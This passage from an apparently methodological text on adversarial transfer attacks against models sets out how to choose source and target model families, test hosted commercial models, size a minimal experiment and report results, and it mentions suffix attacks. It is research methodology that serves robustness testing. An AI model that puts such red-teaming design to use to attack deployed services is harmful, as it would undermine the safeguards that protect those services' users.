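Some laboratories lack the resources to build attacks on many sources. They can reduce the work by using fewer inputs per source and by reusing other groups' published results. Mamede and colleagues released their 240,000 altered images and complete matrices, so anyone with a new detector can test it against 60 sources without building any attacks. Sellam and colleagues released all 25 copies of BERT so that others would not have to train them. Reuse also carries a risk, because many groups may end up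 tuning to the same models and images.

Experimenters can use a closed commercial model as a target, but they cannot train a second copy of it, usually cannot use it as a white-box source, and may find next month that it has changed. If each query costs money and the claim is about commercial services in general, testing 500 inputs on each of ten services is a better use of the budget than testing 5,000 on one. Running all the attacks on a service at about the same time, along with unaltered inputs, helps keep an update from being mistaken for a difference between attacks.

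She also has no complete list of models to sample from. She can make one with a rule, such as the download threshold above, then group the listed models into families and draw at random from each. Her claim then covers the models on that list, and readers can judge whether those models resemble the ones they care about. Mamede and colleagues avoided the problem by building detectors with every combination of a few properties. This design suits claims about the effects of those properties, but it can't give an average for the detectors people use, because they didn't choose the 60 to represent those detectors.

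### A minimum for a small laboratory, and what to report

A reasonable minimum for a general claim that one attack beats another is 3 sources from different families, 10 targets from 10 other families and 500 inputs. This design has 15,000 tests per attack, the same number as the experiment with one source and 3 targets, but it requires only 1,500 adversarial examples per attack instead of 5,000. Researchers can tune the attacks on the sources or a few extra models, so that all 10 target families stay held out. If an attack produces one input for many requests, as a suffix attack does, five runs on each source would give some idea of how much results vary between runs.

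With the spreads in the mixed-effects example, such an experiment has an interval of about ±9 points, so it can establish a large lead but not a lead of 3 or 4 points. A laboratory with only three or four models can still report the results on each, or show that a transferable attack exists.

Whatever its size, an experiment is much easier to judge and reuse if the paper reports:

- the population the claim covers, how the experimenter chose the models, and any she tested but left out;
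- the definition of success, the denominator, and each target's error rate without an attack;
- the full transfer matrix for each attack, with results for every model as well as averages;
- the exact version of each model, the number of trained copies, and the test dates for hosted models;
- the number of attack runs, the result of each, and the computation used per input;
- which models she used for tuning and which she held out;
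- which comparisons she planned and how many she made;
- what every ± figure covers: inputs, attack runs, trained copies, sources or targets.
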